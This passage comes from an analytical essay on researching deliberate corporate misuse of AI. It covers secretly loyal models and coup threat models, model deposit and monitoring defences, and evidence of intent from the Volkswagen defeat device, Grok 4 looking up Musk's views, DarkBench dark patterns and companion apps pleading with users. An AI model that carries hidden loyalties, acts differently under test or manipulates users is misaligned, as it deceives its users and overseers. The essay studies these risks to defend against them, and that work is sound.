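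Threat modelling also led Davidson to propose a defence. Every company could deposit copies of its models in a secure place outside its control, where testers could examine them years later with better methods. An executive who had planted a secret loyalty in a model could then no longer destroy the evidence. Publishing this proposal would mainly show plotters that they were more likely to get caught. Filan pointed out that a company might hand over a different model from the one it runs, and Davidson suggested comparing digital fingerprints of the two.

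The objection hardly applies to research that measures existing products. Finke and Casper open their study of corporate loyalty with the companies' own public statements. Anthropic, for instance, says it doesn't want its model Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. Testing a product against such a promise gives its maker no new idea about how to misuse it.

80,000 Hours also worries about a scramble for power, in which people who believe that everyone else is trying to take control may try to do it first. Any prominent warning could start one, but the most likely trigger is a claim that a coup is feasible and that a rival might be preparing one. A report that a chatbot is slightly biased toward its maker is very unlikely to have this effect.

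80,000 Hours suggests less adversarial wording, but giving rivals a way to check on each other would probably help more. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have reason to support strong protections as long as none of them knows who would win. If they could trust audits of each other's models, they would have less reason to strike first.

Keeping quiet about coups wouldn't remove the danger. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the writer admits to having once thought that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first, but now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power. People can hold the writer's earlier view, and race each other because of it, without reading any research on coups.

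### Objections to all of the research

The risk of losing companies' cooperation applies more widely. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the topic could descend into everyone pointing fingers at specific individuals, whereas it is easy to unite people behind keeping humanity in control of AI. Measuring products instead of writing attack scenarios doesn't avoid this problem and may make it worse, because a study of real products, like Finke and Casper's, names real companies.

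Davidson's answer is to give companies a reason to cooperate. On AXRP, he predicted that governments would want strong assurances before they put a company's AI into military systems. A company should therefore want a product that people can trust even if they think its staff are crooks. Controls on how staff use AI would also protect the company from spies, and managers can introduce these controls for everyone while nobody has a reason to object.

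Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suspected that only companies that were never going to do anything bad would adopt such controls. Davidson hopes that the controls will spread while they still look like ordinary good practice, and then become legal requirements. This might work for audits and logs, but it does little for a researcher who has already found something embarrassing and needs the company's help to explain it. Neither Davidson nor 80,000 Hours offers evidence of how companies have reacted to such research, so any estimate of how much cooperation researchers would lose is a guess. The loss would also mostly affect work that requires inside access, since anyone can test a model that is on sale.

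A different objection is that the research is unnecessary because society already has ways to deal with powerful people who break the rules. Courts can demand documents, journalists can find sources, and competition authorities can sue a company that becomes a monopoly. 80,000 Hours accepts that regulators' ordinary response might be enough, because voters, the media and officials will all fight to keep the power they have.

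The argument that existing institutions can handle misuse is most convincing at the commercial scale. Consumer regulators don't need a theory of coups to act against a chatbot that manipulates lonely people, although someone still has to measure the manipulation. But at the political scale, existing institutions depend on people who are willing to report wrongdoing. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that if a company asked its staff to keep quiet about a coup today, the request would backfire. An AI workforce, however, might never contact a journalist, so this protection will weaken as companies replace their staff with AI.

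The law has gaps as well. Davidson wasn't confident that the text of the American constitution rules out an army of robots loyal to the president, because it wasn't written with robots in mind. Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), considers it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others because its AI is improving so fast, and using antitrust law against a company that is winning on the merits would go against the spirit of that law. Even a successful case wouldn't reveal whether a model had a secret loyalty.

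### Whether misaligned AI matters more

Many people who take very advanced AI seriously would rather work on misalignment. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that they expected alignment to be very hard, which made an AI takeover likely. They also thought AI with alien values would be much worse than a human dictator, who might still build a future other people would find worthwhile. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* anticipates another objection, that researchers have already spent a decade on AI with hidden goals and secret loyalties are nothing new. If this objection is right, anyone who could work on misalignment instead should do so.

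On likelihood, Davidson replies that a secret loyalty is easier to produce than a scheming AI, which develops its own aims and hides them. A scheming AI has to work out by itself how to pass every test, whereas a person who wants a secret loyalty can put a great deal of effort into making it pass. Anyone who thinks AI could scheme should therefore accept that secret loyalties are possible too. But a secret loyalty also needs someone who wants it and can get away with ordering it, so it could be less likely than scheming even if it is easier to produce.

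He also thinks people underestimate how bad a human takeover could be. People who seize power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and those who share it tend to settle on fairer rules than any of them would impose alone. These are good reasons to fear a dictatorship, but they don't show that it would be as bad as extinction.

Banerjee thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, for several reasons:

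- A human has to give the order, so a company can monitor what its staff ask AI systems to do. This may be easier than monitoring AI that is much cleverer than its overseers.
- The list of people whom a model might serve is short. He estimates about 25 of high priority, and 500 to 2,000 of low priority if the list includes every insider with access to the training systems.
- A secret loyalty in one company's model is no reason to expect one in another's, so models from different companies can check each other. If alignment turns out to be very hard, every company may fail at it together.
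- A company that catches the culprit can keep that person away from its models, while misalignment may return in the next round of training.
- Defenders might be able to repeat an attacker's procedure and learn what traces it leaves. Banerjee calls this "a pretty weak claim".

Most of these advantages shrink when the culprit runs the company. He may decide who reads the logs, and he is harder to fire than an engineer. Checking one company's model against another's also requires a rival of similar ability, and Banerjee himself thinks the leading company will probably have no such rival at some point. Even if Banerjee is right that the problem is easier, it doesn't follow that fewer people should work on it, because an extra researcher may achieve more on a manageable problem than on one that has resisted years of effort.

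Filan suggested on AXRP that misalignment might discourage coups. A leader who knows that AI can hide its loyalties has to worry that it is hiding them from him, and even a 5% chance of handing the world to a misaligned AI seems like a big risk for somebody with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that companies may already accept such risks whenever they release a model, and that planting a loyalty needn't add much risk. But he agreed that the fear would help discourage coups, because a leader planning one would probably have to push his AI into the military faster than normal.

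If fear of misalignment holds leaders back, solving alignment would remove that restraint as soon as everyone knew it was solved. Some people should therefore study deliberate misuse while others work on alignment. As Ngo argues, the two groups could share much of the technical work.

### Companies and governments

Measures that restrain companies can also strengthen governments. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A researcher who studied only developers might miss this and recommend that the state take over all advanced AI.

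Davidson thinks a single government project could reduce today's risk of a coup if its designers had that risk in mind from the start, mostly because, in his view, very little constrains AI companies now and little would stop a president from demanding AI without safeguards. But he told AXRP that he would prefer several companies under careful regulation. One company's AI could then control a military robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down.

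This objection applies much more to some of the policies that might come out of the research than to the research itself, which is one way to find out which policies have this defect. People who design safeguards against chief executives should therefore also ask what a president could do with them. AI systems that refuse illegal orders from anyone would pass this test fairly well.

But such systems could also make a country too rigid. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and asked whether AI systems that always upheld the law would prevent such healthy changes. Davidson accepted that even a careful version might lock in too much. He suggested in his interview with 80,000 Hours that AI systems could support a fundamental change once they had confirmed that a very wide group of people agreed to it. Somebody would still have to decide who belongs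 to that group and how many must agree, and a chief executive or a president could try to influence those decisions too.

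## How intent can be shown from outside a company

Researchers can argue for studying deliberate misuse without accusing anyone. But once they find something odd in a real product, somebody will ask whether the company intended it, and outsiders rarely have a good way to answer. Engineers have two established ways of studying failures, but neither shows intent.

When a car's brakes fail, safety engineers want to know which part broke, under what conditions, and how to stop it from happening again. They usually don't investigate motive, partly because people who expect blame stop reporting problems.

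Security engineers test a system against an assumed adversary. Someone testing a lock supposes that a burglar has certain tools and ten minutes, then checks whether the lock would hold. The burglar is hypothetical, so the tester accuses no one. An auditor can study an AI company in the same way, by supposing that its chief executive wants a secretly loyal model and checking whether anything would stop him.

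A safety study can establish that a chatbot pleads with lonely users, but accident, negligence, knowing indifference and intent can all produce the same pleading. A security study can establish that managers could have ordered the pleading without much risk of getting caught, which doesn't show that they did. Even together, the two studies show only a harmful product and an opportunity to have planned it. To say that a company meant harm, one needs evidence about what people there knew and wanted. Outsiders can look for four kinds:

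- Internal documents: an email or design note can record a purpose in somebody's own words. This is the most direct evidence, though one employee's email may not reflect what the company decided.
- Persistence after notice: the company learns of the harm, could fix it at a reasonable cost, and doesn't. This shows at least knowing indifference, provided the warning reached someone who could act on it.
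- Concealment: people who lie about a product or destroy records probably know that something is wrong. Silence is much weaker evidence, because companies also keep quiet to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits.
- Behaviour that changes under test: a product behaves well only when it detects a test. Somebody probably knew what the testers would look for and built in the difference.

A system behaving differently when tested is less reliable evidence of intent for AI than for ordinary software. A programmer has to write the code that lets a car recognise a test, but an AI model can learn during training to recognise tests and behave differently in them, without anyone planning it.

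### Volkswagen

The scandal over Volkswagen's diesel cars eventually produced all four kinds of evidence, but it began with a small project meant to measure emissions rather than to find wrongdoing. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, then paid a team at West Virginia University to test diesel cars sold in the United States. According to the team's slides from a later conference, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. The team had proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000.

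Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) describe the tests in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They scanned three cars for fault codes and found none. Then they fitted portable measuring equipment and drove the cars on five Californian routes covering motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the cars went through the official test on rollers at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, where the team also checked its portable equipment against the laboratory's. The report called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, and the later slides identify them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW.

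| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the official laboratory test (limit about 0.04 g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km |
| Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hills | No data |

Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory and failed badly on the road. Thompson and colleagues looked for technical causes and suggested no motive. They speculated that the Jetta's NOx trap stopped working properly while the car was burning soot out of its particle filter. They limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

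An innocent explanation was available at the time. The Passat used a common method of cleaning diesel exhaust that earlier research had found works poorly in slow city traffic, because the exhaust is too cool. The BMW used the same technology and met the limit on most routes, which showed that a company could do better but didn't explain why Volkswagen hadn't. If the team had accused Volkswagen of cheating in 2014, the accusation would have been a correct guess.

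The investigation established intent because regulators could demand an explanation. Volkswagen signed a statement of facts as part of its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. According to the statement, the Californian regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical issues, explanations they knew were false. Around the same time, the company issued a software update that it presented as an improvement. The update helped the cars recognise tests by checking the angle of the steering wheel, which stays straight when a car is tested on rollers.

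The regulators then threatened to refuse approval for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told the Californian regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating to regulators on 3 September. On 18 September, 16 months after the road-test report, the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* publicly accused Volkswagen of using a "defeat device", software that evades emissions rules.

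Most of the proof of intent came from inside the company. According to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, the statement of facts draws heavily on an investigation that Volkswagen itself commissioned from a law firm. In 2006, supervisors realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American emissions limits and sell well, so they had engineers write software that recognised the official test and cut emissions only during the test. One engineer warned colleagues by email that an early version was "pure" cheating on the test cycle. When others objected that November, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2015, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

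Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Loretta Lynch, then the US Attorney General, said a "level of knowledge and intent" set Volkswagen apart from other carmakers. But the supervisors in the statement of facts all ranked below Volkswagen's management board, and the statement doesn't establish that the company's top leaders ordered the cheating. The company was legally responsible for what the supervisors did in their jobs, so in law Volkswagen intended the cheating, but someone studying corporate misuse would still want to know which people intended it.

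For an outside researcher, the most useful part of the case is the comparison between the official test and ordinary driving. It exposed a gap that Volkswagen had to explain, and the company's false explanations became evidence too. Carder and colleagues later suggested that regulators use surprise tests or change their tests periodically. Like security engineers, regulators would then be allowing for the possibility that a carmaker might cheat, but they would not be accusing any carmaker, because the rule would apply to all of them. AI testers could do something similar by comparing a model's answers to well-known test questions with its answers to new ones that resemble ordinary use.

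Measurements can sometimes support a stronger claim. For a later study of diesel cars in Europe, the ICCT used an engine's expected behaviour and data from other vehicles to work out how much it should emit. It then set one threshold above which a prohibited defeat device was likely and a higher one above which it was almost certain. At least 77% of the tests and vehicle averages it examined had suspicious emissions. To set such thresholds for AI, researchers would need to know how much a model favours its maker when nobody has tried to make it do so. Finke and Casper's study of corporate loyalty is a start, but it uses other companies' models as the baseline, and those may have their own biases.

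### Grok 4

There is much less evidence about Grok 4, the xAI model that looked up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered some political questions. In July 2025, Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations in its answer referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025) reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt and described it in *Grok*, a post on his programming blog. He asked Grok which side it supported and told it to answer in one word. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

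The simplest explanation would have been an instruction from xAI, so Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. The text Grok gave him contained an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy, but it didn't mention Musk. When Willison then asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. He guessed that Grok tended to look up Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

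xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reported, xAI had updated the prompt to say that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

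Willison's rewording supports this account. If xAI had trained Grok to spread Musk's views, it would be odd for the model to behave differently when a question used "one" instead of "you". However, Grok can answer the same question differently each time. In another user's test, it looked up its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". A few attempts with each wording therefore prove little. Grok's visible reasoning also counts somewhat against a secret plan, since any user could read that it was searching for Musk's views.

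But xAI's explanation covers only why a model might consult its owner, not whether xAI's training encouraged this or whether anyone at the company had noticed it before release. According to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, xAI had published no system card, a technical account of a model that companies usually provide at launch, and didn't answer a request for comment at the time. Neither fact is strong evidence of concealment, because xAI did explain itself a few days later. The quick correction is also weak evidence about intent, because a company would want to fix the behavior whether it had made an honest mistake or been caught in deliberate misuse.

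Outsiders could have tested xAI's explanation further by telling Grok that another company had built it and asking the same questions many times. If Grok had then looked up that company's chief executive, xAI's explanation would have become much more believable. If it had still looked up Musk, the likely reason would have been that its training gave him special importance. Even that could have been an accident, since a model trained on many of Musk's posts might treat him as an authority.

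An investigator would need xAI's records to tell with any confidence whether the behaviour was deliberate or accidental. The most informative would be the instructions for grading Grok's answers during training, saved versions of the model that show when the behaviour appeared, and the results of tests before release. An instruction to reward agreement with Musk would show design. If the tests had revealed the searches and managers had released the model anyway, that would be knowing indifference. If nobody had tested political questions at all, it would look more like negligence. The public evidence shows that the behaviour occurred and that xAI knew of it by mid-July 2025, but not that xAI intended it.

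### Tests of chatbots and companion apps

Larger studies measure such behaviour more systematically, but some also describe it in words that imply intent. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested AI models for dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. With help from AI models, they wrote 660 prompts to elicit six kinds of behaviour, such as favouring the maker's products or pretending to be a friend to keep a user talking. They gave each prompt once to 14 models from five companies, and three of those models judged the 9,240 answers. The judge from Google's Gemini family rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did.

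On average, the judges found dark patterns in 48% of answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 61%. The most common pattern was changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it, which appeared in 79% of the relevant answers. Attempts to retain the user appeared in 77%, and bias towards the maker's brand in 29%. Because the researchers designed the prompts to bring out bad behaviour, these rates don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. The models are also old now, and the researchers couldn't systematically test the private system prompts that companies add to their chatbots.

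DarkBench's abstract says that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the experiment can't show this. A model could rank its maker's chatbot first because an engineer trained it to, or because its training data included a lot of the company's marketing. Kran and colleagues think that models from the same company behave alike probably because they share training data and technology, though they also suggest that the rates may reflect a company's values and policies. Brand bias varied even within one company, from 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 64% for GPT-4. Either a deliberate policy or the training data could have changed between the two models. DarkBench therefore shows brand bias under unfriendly questioning, but not that a company knew about it or intended it.

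De Freitas and colleagues, who found manipulative farewells on companion apps, offer more evidence about motive. A company can profit from pleading with departing users only if it can tell that they are leaving, so the researchers counted how often people say goodbye to chatbots. People said goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users often tell the app when they are about to leave. The apps earn money mostly from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, and in experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

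However, the last of those experiments makes the motive less clear. The messages that kept people in the conversation also made them more inclined to abandon the app, criticise it to others and think the company legally liable. The neediest and most coercive messages provoked these reactions most strongly. A company that knew about these reactions might well decide against such messages, while one that tracked only minutes of use might encourage them. The study shows an effect and a plausible incentive. An incentive makes intent more likely, but every company that sells a chatbot has some incentive to keep its users, including companies whose chatbots don't pressure people to stay.

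Researchers could, with fairly little effort, get evidence that a company knew about the behavior by repeating such a study. They would send each company its own results, ask it to confirm that a responsible manager had read them, wait a few months and run the same test again. If the rate had not changed, it would be hard to blame ignorance, although the company might still reply that the fix was difficult or that it disputed the method. Finke and Casper's study would also suit this approach.

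### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, the news agency Reuters learned what Meta had approved for its chatbots from an internal document, rather than by inferring it from the chatbots' answers. The document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, set out in more than 200 pages what staff and contractors should accept from the chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document said that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

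Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. It did so after Reuters asked about them. Stone also admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to provide the updated document.

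The document is better evidence of knowledge than any test of a chatbot's answers, because people at Meta wrote the rule and others approved it. It's less clear how much each person knew, since a lawyer who signs off on 200 pages may have read only a few closely. The claim that the rule was an error is hard to accept without more detail, because the same rules forbade chatbots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had apparently thought about where to draw the line.

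Meta had also been warned about its chatbots. The campaign group ParentsTogether Action had issued an advisory about them four months earlier, according to Common Dreams, and the Wall Street Journal had already reported that they flirted with teenagers. In his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Senator Ed Markey used the word "again" when he urged the company to keep minors away from them. These warnings make it more likely that managers knew what the chatbots did, but don't show that they knew what was in the rules.

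An advocate quoted by Common Dreams said the policy was not an oversight but "a system designed to normalize inappropriate interactions with minors". The document doesn't establish that. It described its standards as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it permitted these conversations without making them a goal. Nothing in the Reuters story shows that anyone at Meta wanted them or expected to earn money from them. A message arguing that flirtation keeps teenagers on the app would be evidence that someone did.

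In his *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft and marked-up version of the standards, and said he intended to learn who had approved them and how long they had applied. Drafts could show whether the passage about children was included by mistake, or whether somebody objected to it and was overruled.

### Adding up the evidence

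Investigators usually have to combine several pieces of evidence, none of which is decisive. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a company's managers ordered its companion chatbot to plead with distressed users. Then a former employee says they did. People with a grudge sometimes invent such stories, so the researcher judges the statement to be only four times as likely if the managers gave the order as if they didn't. The odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%.

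Next, somebody leaks a planning note that recommends the pleading. The researcher judges that such a note is ten times as likely to turn up if the managers gave the order as if they didn't. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds that the managers gave the order rise to 40 to 19, a probability of about 68%.

A former employee's statement and such a note are independent if the statement makes the note neither more nor less likely among companies whose managers gave the order, and the same holds among companies whose managers didn't. They are not independent if the employee never heard the managers say anything and was only repeating the note. Anyone who already has the note then learns nothing more from the statement, so the factor of four no longer applies and the odds are 10 to 19.

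| Evidence | Odds that the managers gave the order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The employee's statement | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| The statement and the note, if independent | 40 to 19 | 68% |
| The statement and the note, if the employee was repeating the note | 10 to 19 | 34% |

If the employee had forged the note, even 34% would be too high.

The same mistake is easy to make with real cases. Howard and Willison both found Grok looking up Musk's views, and the news site TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on several topics. The three tests leave little doubt that it happened, but multiplying their likelihood ratios for intent would be wrong, because an accidental quirk would have shown up in all three just as a deliberate design would. The Volkswagen evidence was more varied. A measurement on the road, a false explanation to a regulator and an email from 2006 are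 unlikely to share one innocent cause.

The result also depends on which alternative to intent the researcher considers. A note that only observed that distressed users stay longest would be quite likely at a company whose managers never ordered the pleading but knew about it and let it continue. The note would therefore be strong evidence against an accident but almost no evidence against knowing indifference. The starting probability also affects the result, and a researcher who started at 1% instead of 5% would reach only 29% after the same two independent pieces of evidence.

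A 68% probability that the managers gave the order is ample reason for a regulator to demand the company's records or for a researcher to repeat the tests. But it leaves almost a one in three chance that they gave no such order, which is too much doubt for a researcher to publish that the company meant to harm its users, even without the risk of a defamation suit.

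## How funding shapes which threats are studied

Researchers may know what evidence would show that a company meant harm but have no funding to collect it. The team that measured Volkswagen's emissions received little more than a third of its proposed budget, from a research organisation that did not sell cars. Some of the money for AI research comes from the companies that build AI, or from people who own shares in them, and these funders have little reason to pay for studies of the companies' misconduct.

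Take a company that sells companion chatbots and offers universities grants for research on loneliness. It could affect the research in four ways:

- Choosing topics: the company pays for studies of why people become lonely, and for none on how its chatbot says goodbye.
- Selecting researchers: it gives the grants to psychologists who already think chatbots relieve loneliness. They believe what they believed before, but now they can publish more.
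- Altering findings: it presses a researcher to drop an embarrassing result, or she picks a measure on which the chatbot does well.
- Caution in advance: nobody at the company says anything, but an applicant leaves the farewells out of her proposal because she guesses they would sink it.

Each of these leaves different evidence. A funder's calls for proposals and list of grants show which topics it chose, and a list of rejected applications would show this better. Detecting the selection of researchers requires checking dates, since a selected researcher held the convenient view before receiving the money. Altered findings can leave traces in drafts and emails, or funded studies may tend to reach conclusions more favorable to the funder than independent studies of the same question do. Caution leaves almost no evidence, because the funder never receives the application it might have rejected.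 Finding it would require asking researchers in confidence or comparing their early drafts with what they submitted.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to count how many academics have taken money from large technology companies. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco-industry effort to recruit friendly scientists. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021, so it describes the field before ChatGPT.

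The Abdallas looked through the websites and CVs of the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They counted a professor as directly funded if any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI, had ever given them a grant or award. Of the 49 professors who had published on AI ethics or fairness, 33 disclosed enough information to be classified. Nineteen of those 33, or 58%, had received direct funding. When the Abdallas also counted past jobs, internships and company-funded doctorates, the number rose to 32 of 33.

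The 58% leaves out 16 professors whose funding is unknown. If none of them had taken company money, the true share would be 39%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. The figure also treats one small award at the start of a career the same as a large recent grant. In the paper's tables, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had taken company money, which is also 58%. Ethics researchers were therefore no more likely to have company money than AI researchers in general, and these numbers are not evidence that companies sought out their potential critics.

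The counts also say nothing about what the professors wrote. The abstract nevertheless describes Big Tech as "actively distorting the academic landscape", while the body of the paper claims, at minimum, a perceived conflict of interest. (A conflict of interest is a tie, usually of money or employment, that could bias a researcher's judgement whether or not it does.)

The Abdallas rely on a comparison with tobacco to argue that financial ties distort research. In 1954, American cigarette makers promised in newspaper advertisements to cooperate with people who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 claimed to have given more than $130 million to independent scientists. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects, turning down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and looking for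 ones that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

This is strong evidence that a funder chose topics on purpose, but it became public only because litigation forced the industry to release its files. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that no lawsuit had forced technology companies to release theirs, that the two industries affect society differently, and that most people consider technology companies a benefit overall. Cigarette makers needed people to doubt the main finding about their product, whereas an AI company can tolerate a good deal of research on its models' faults and may even want it, because faults drive customers away. The comparison with tobacco fits research on deliberate misuse better, since no company gains from having its own wrongdoing proved.

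### Whether topics differ with ties

Social media research offers a better test of whether company ties are associated with particular topics. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written papers with their staff. They counted only ties within the journals' disclosure periods of three to five years.

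Industry ties were present in 49% of the papers, though a reader could have identified only 20% from the papers themselves. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had an industry tie. The most common kind was past collaboration, and having written a paper with a Microsoft employee is a much weaker tie than being funded by Microsoft. So the 49% doesn't mean that companies paid for half of the research.

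The researchers then sorted the papers into five topics by how much their reference lists overlapped. If ties had nothing to do with topic, about half of the papers on each topic would have one. That was roughly true for mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. Ties were more common in research on misinformation sharing, which often tests how people respond to false headlines. They were less common in research on platform dynamics, which the researchers think is more likely to reveal harm from the platforms themselves.

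Researchers' topics differed with their ties to companies, in the direction one would expect if companies preferred research on their users to research on themselves. A study of who shares false headlines focuses on problems among users, much as a study of outsider misuse does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether company money moved researchers from one topic to another or went to people who were already there. The difference may also arise because researchers who want to test warning labels on a real platform need the platform's help, and getting that help creates a tie.

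Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had ties to industry, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the company support, measured in years. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie, and about a third of the 80 academic editors had one. The researchers assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who gave their names, and estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. They conclude that at most one paper in five was independent of industry influence, but this counts every tie as influence.

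### Shifting a field without changing anyone's mind

An earlier opinion article by the same four researchers, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), explains how such a pattern could arise. It uses the term "industrial selection" for when an industry funds the scientists whose views and methods suit it, without otherwise interfering with their work.

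Suppose a hundred researchers study companion chatbots. Half run short experiments that seldom detect harm, and half follow users for years and detect it more often. The companies give grants to 20 of those who run short experiments, and each of the 20 then publishes three papers while every other researcher publishes one. Short experiments now account for 90 of the 140 papers, or 64% instead of 50%, though no researcher has switched methods or misreported anything. The funded researchers are also more likely to be promoted and to referee other people's work. According to the article, something similar happened with heart-rhythm drugs, when pharmaceutical companies funded only scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective.

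Companies can also fund valid and even important research that draws attention to other causes of a problem. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on obesity and lack of exercise. An AI company could do the same by funding excellent research on terrorists who misuse chatbots, without anyone involved having to say anything false.

The article is less convincing on altered findings. One of its examples compares the statistical thresholds used in two studies. In a 2010 study of well-being, researchers at Meta accepted a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) for calling a benefit significant. A 2024 study by Meta and academics estimated that giving up the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The uncorrected result would have passed the usual, stricter threshold (p = 0.015). After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers called it not significant (p = 0.076), though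 it would still have met the 2010 threshold. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and different teams ran the two studies 14 years apart, so the apparent use of a stricter rule for harms than for benefits is weak evidence of altered findings.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also write that industry-driven manipulation of this research is "already well underway". Manipulation implies intent, but industrial selection, as they describe it, doesn't require any. The evidence that funding is linked to results is firmer in medicine, where research they cite shows that studies paid for by drug and device makers routinely report higher effectiveness than other studies do.

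Company-funded work may also reach more people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit organisations funded 51%. Of the company-funded papers, 12% became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

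If newcomers learn from famous papers which problems matter, a company's preferences could spread well beyond the people it pays. A student who keeps reading that misuse is something users do may never think to ask about developers. Citation counts don't measure this effect, though, and companies may be funding people who already write influential papers. The study's "Big Tech" category is also broader than its title suggests, because it includes every funder that was neither public nor non-profit, even much smaller companies. And since a Google employee has no grant to acknowledge, some papers written inside companies may have been counted as unfunded.

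The study also shows how findings about industry ties can be overstated when they are cited. It cites the Abdallas as finding financial ties in 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in "top AI journals", but they had looked at 17 opinion pieces in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had an author with a tie.

### Caution before anyone asks for it

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to learn why so few studies in the field involve human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Possible damage to their careers scored only 0.9. One interviewee lost a major grant and couldn't run a planned $300,000 study. Another said computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper.

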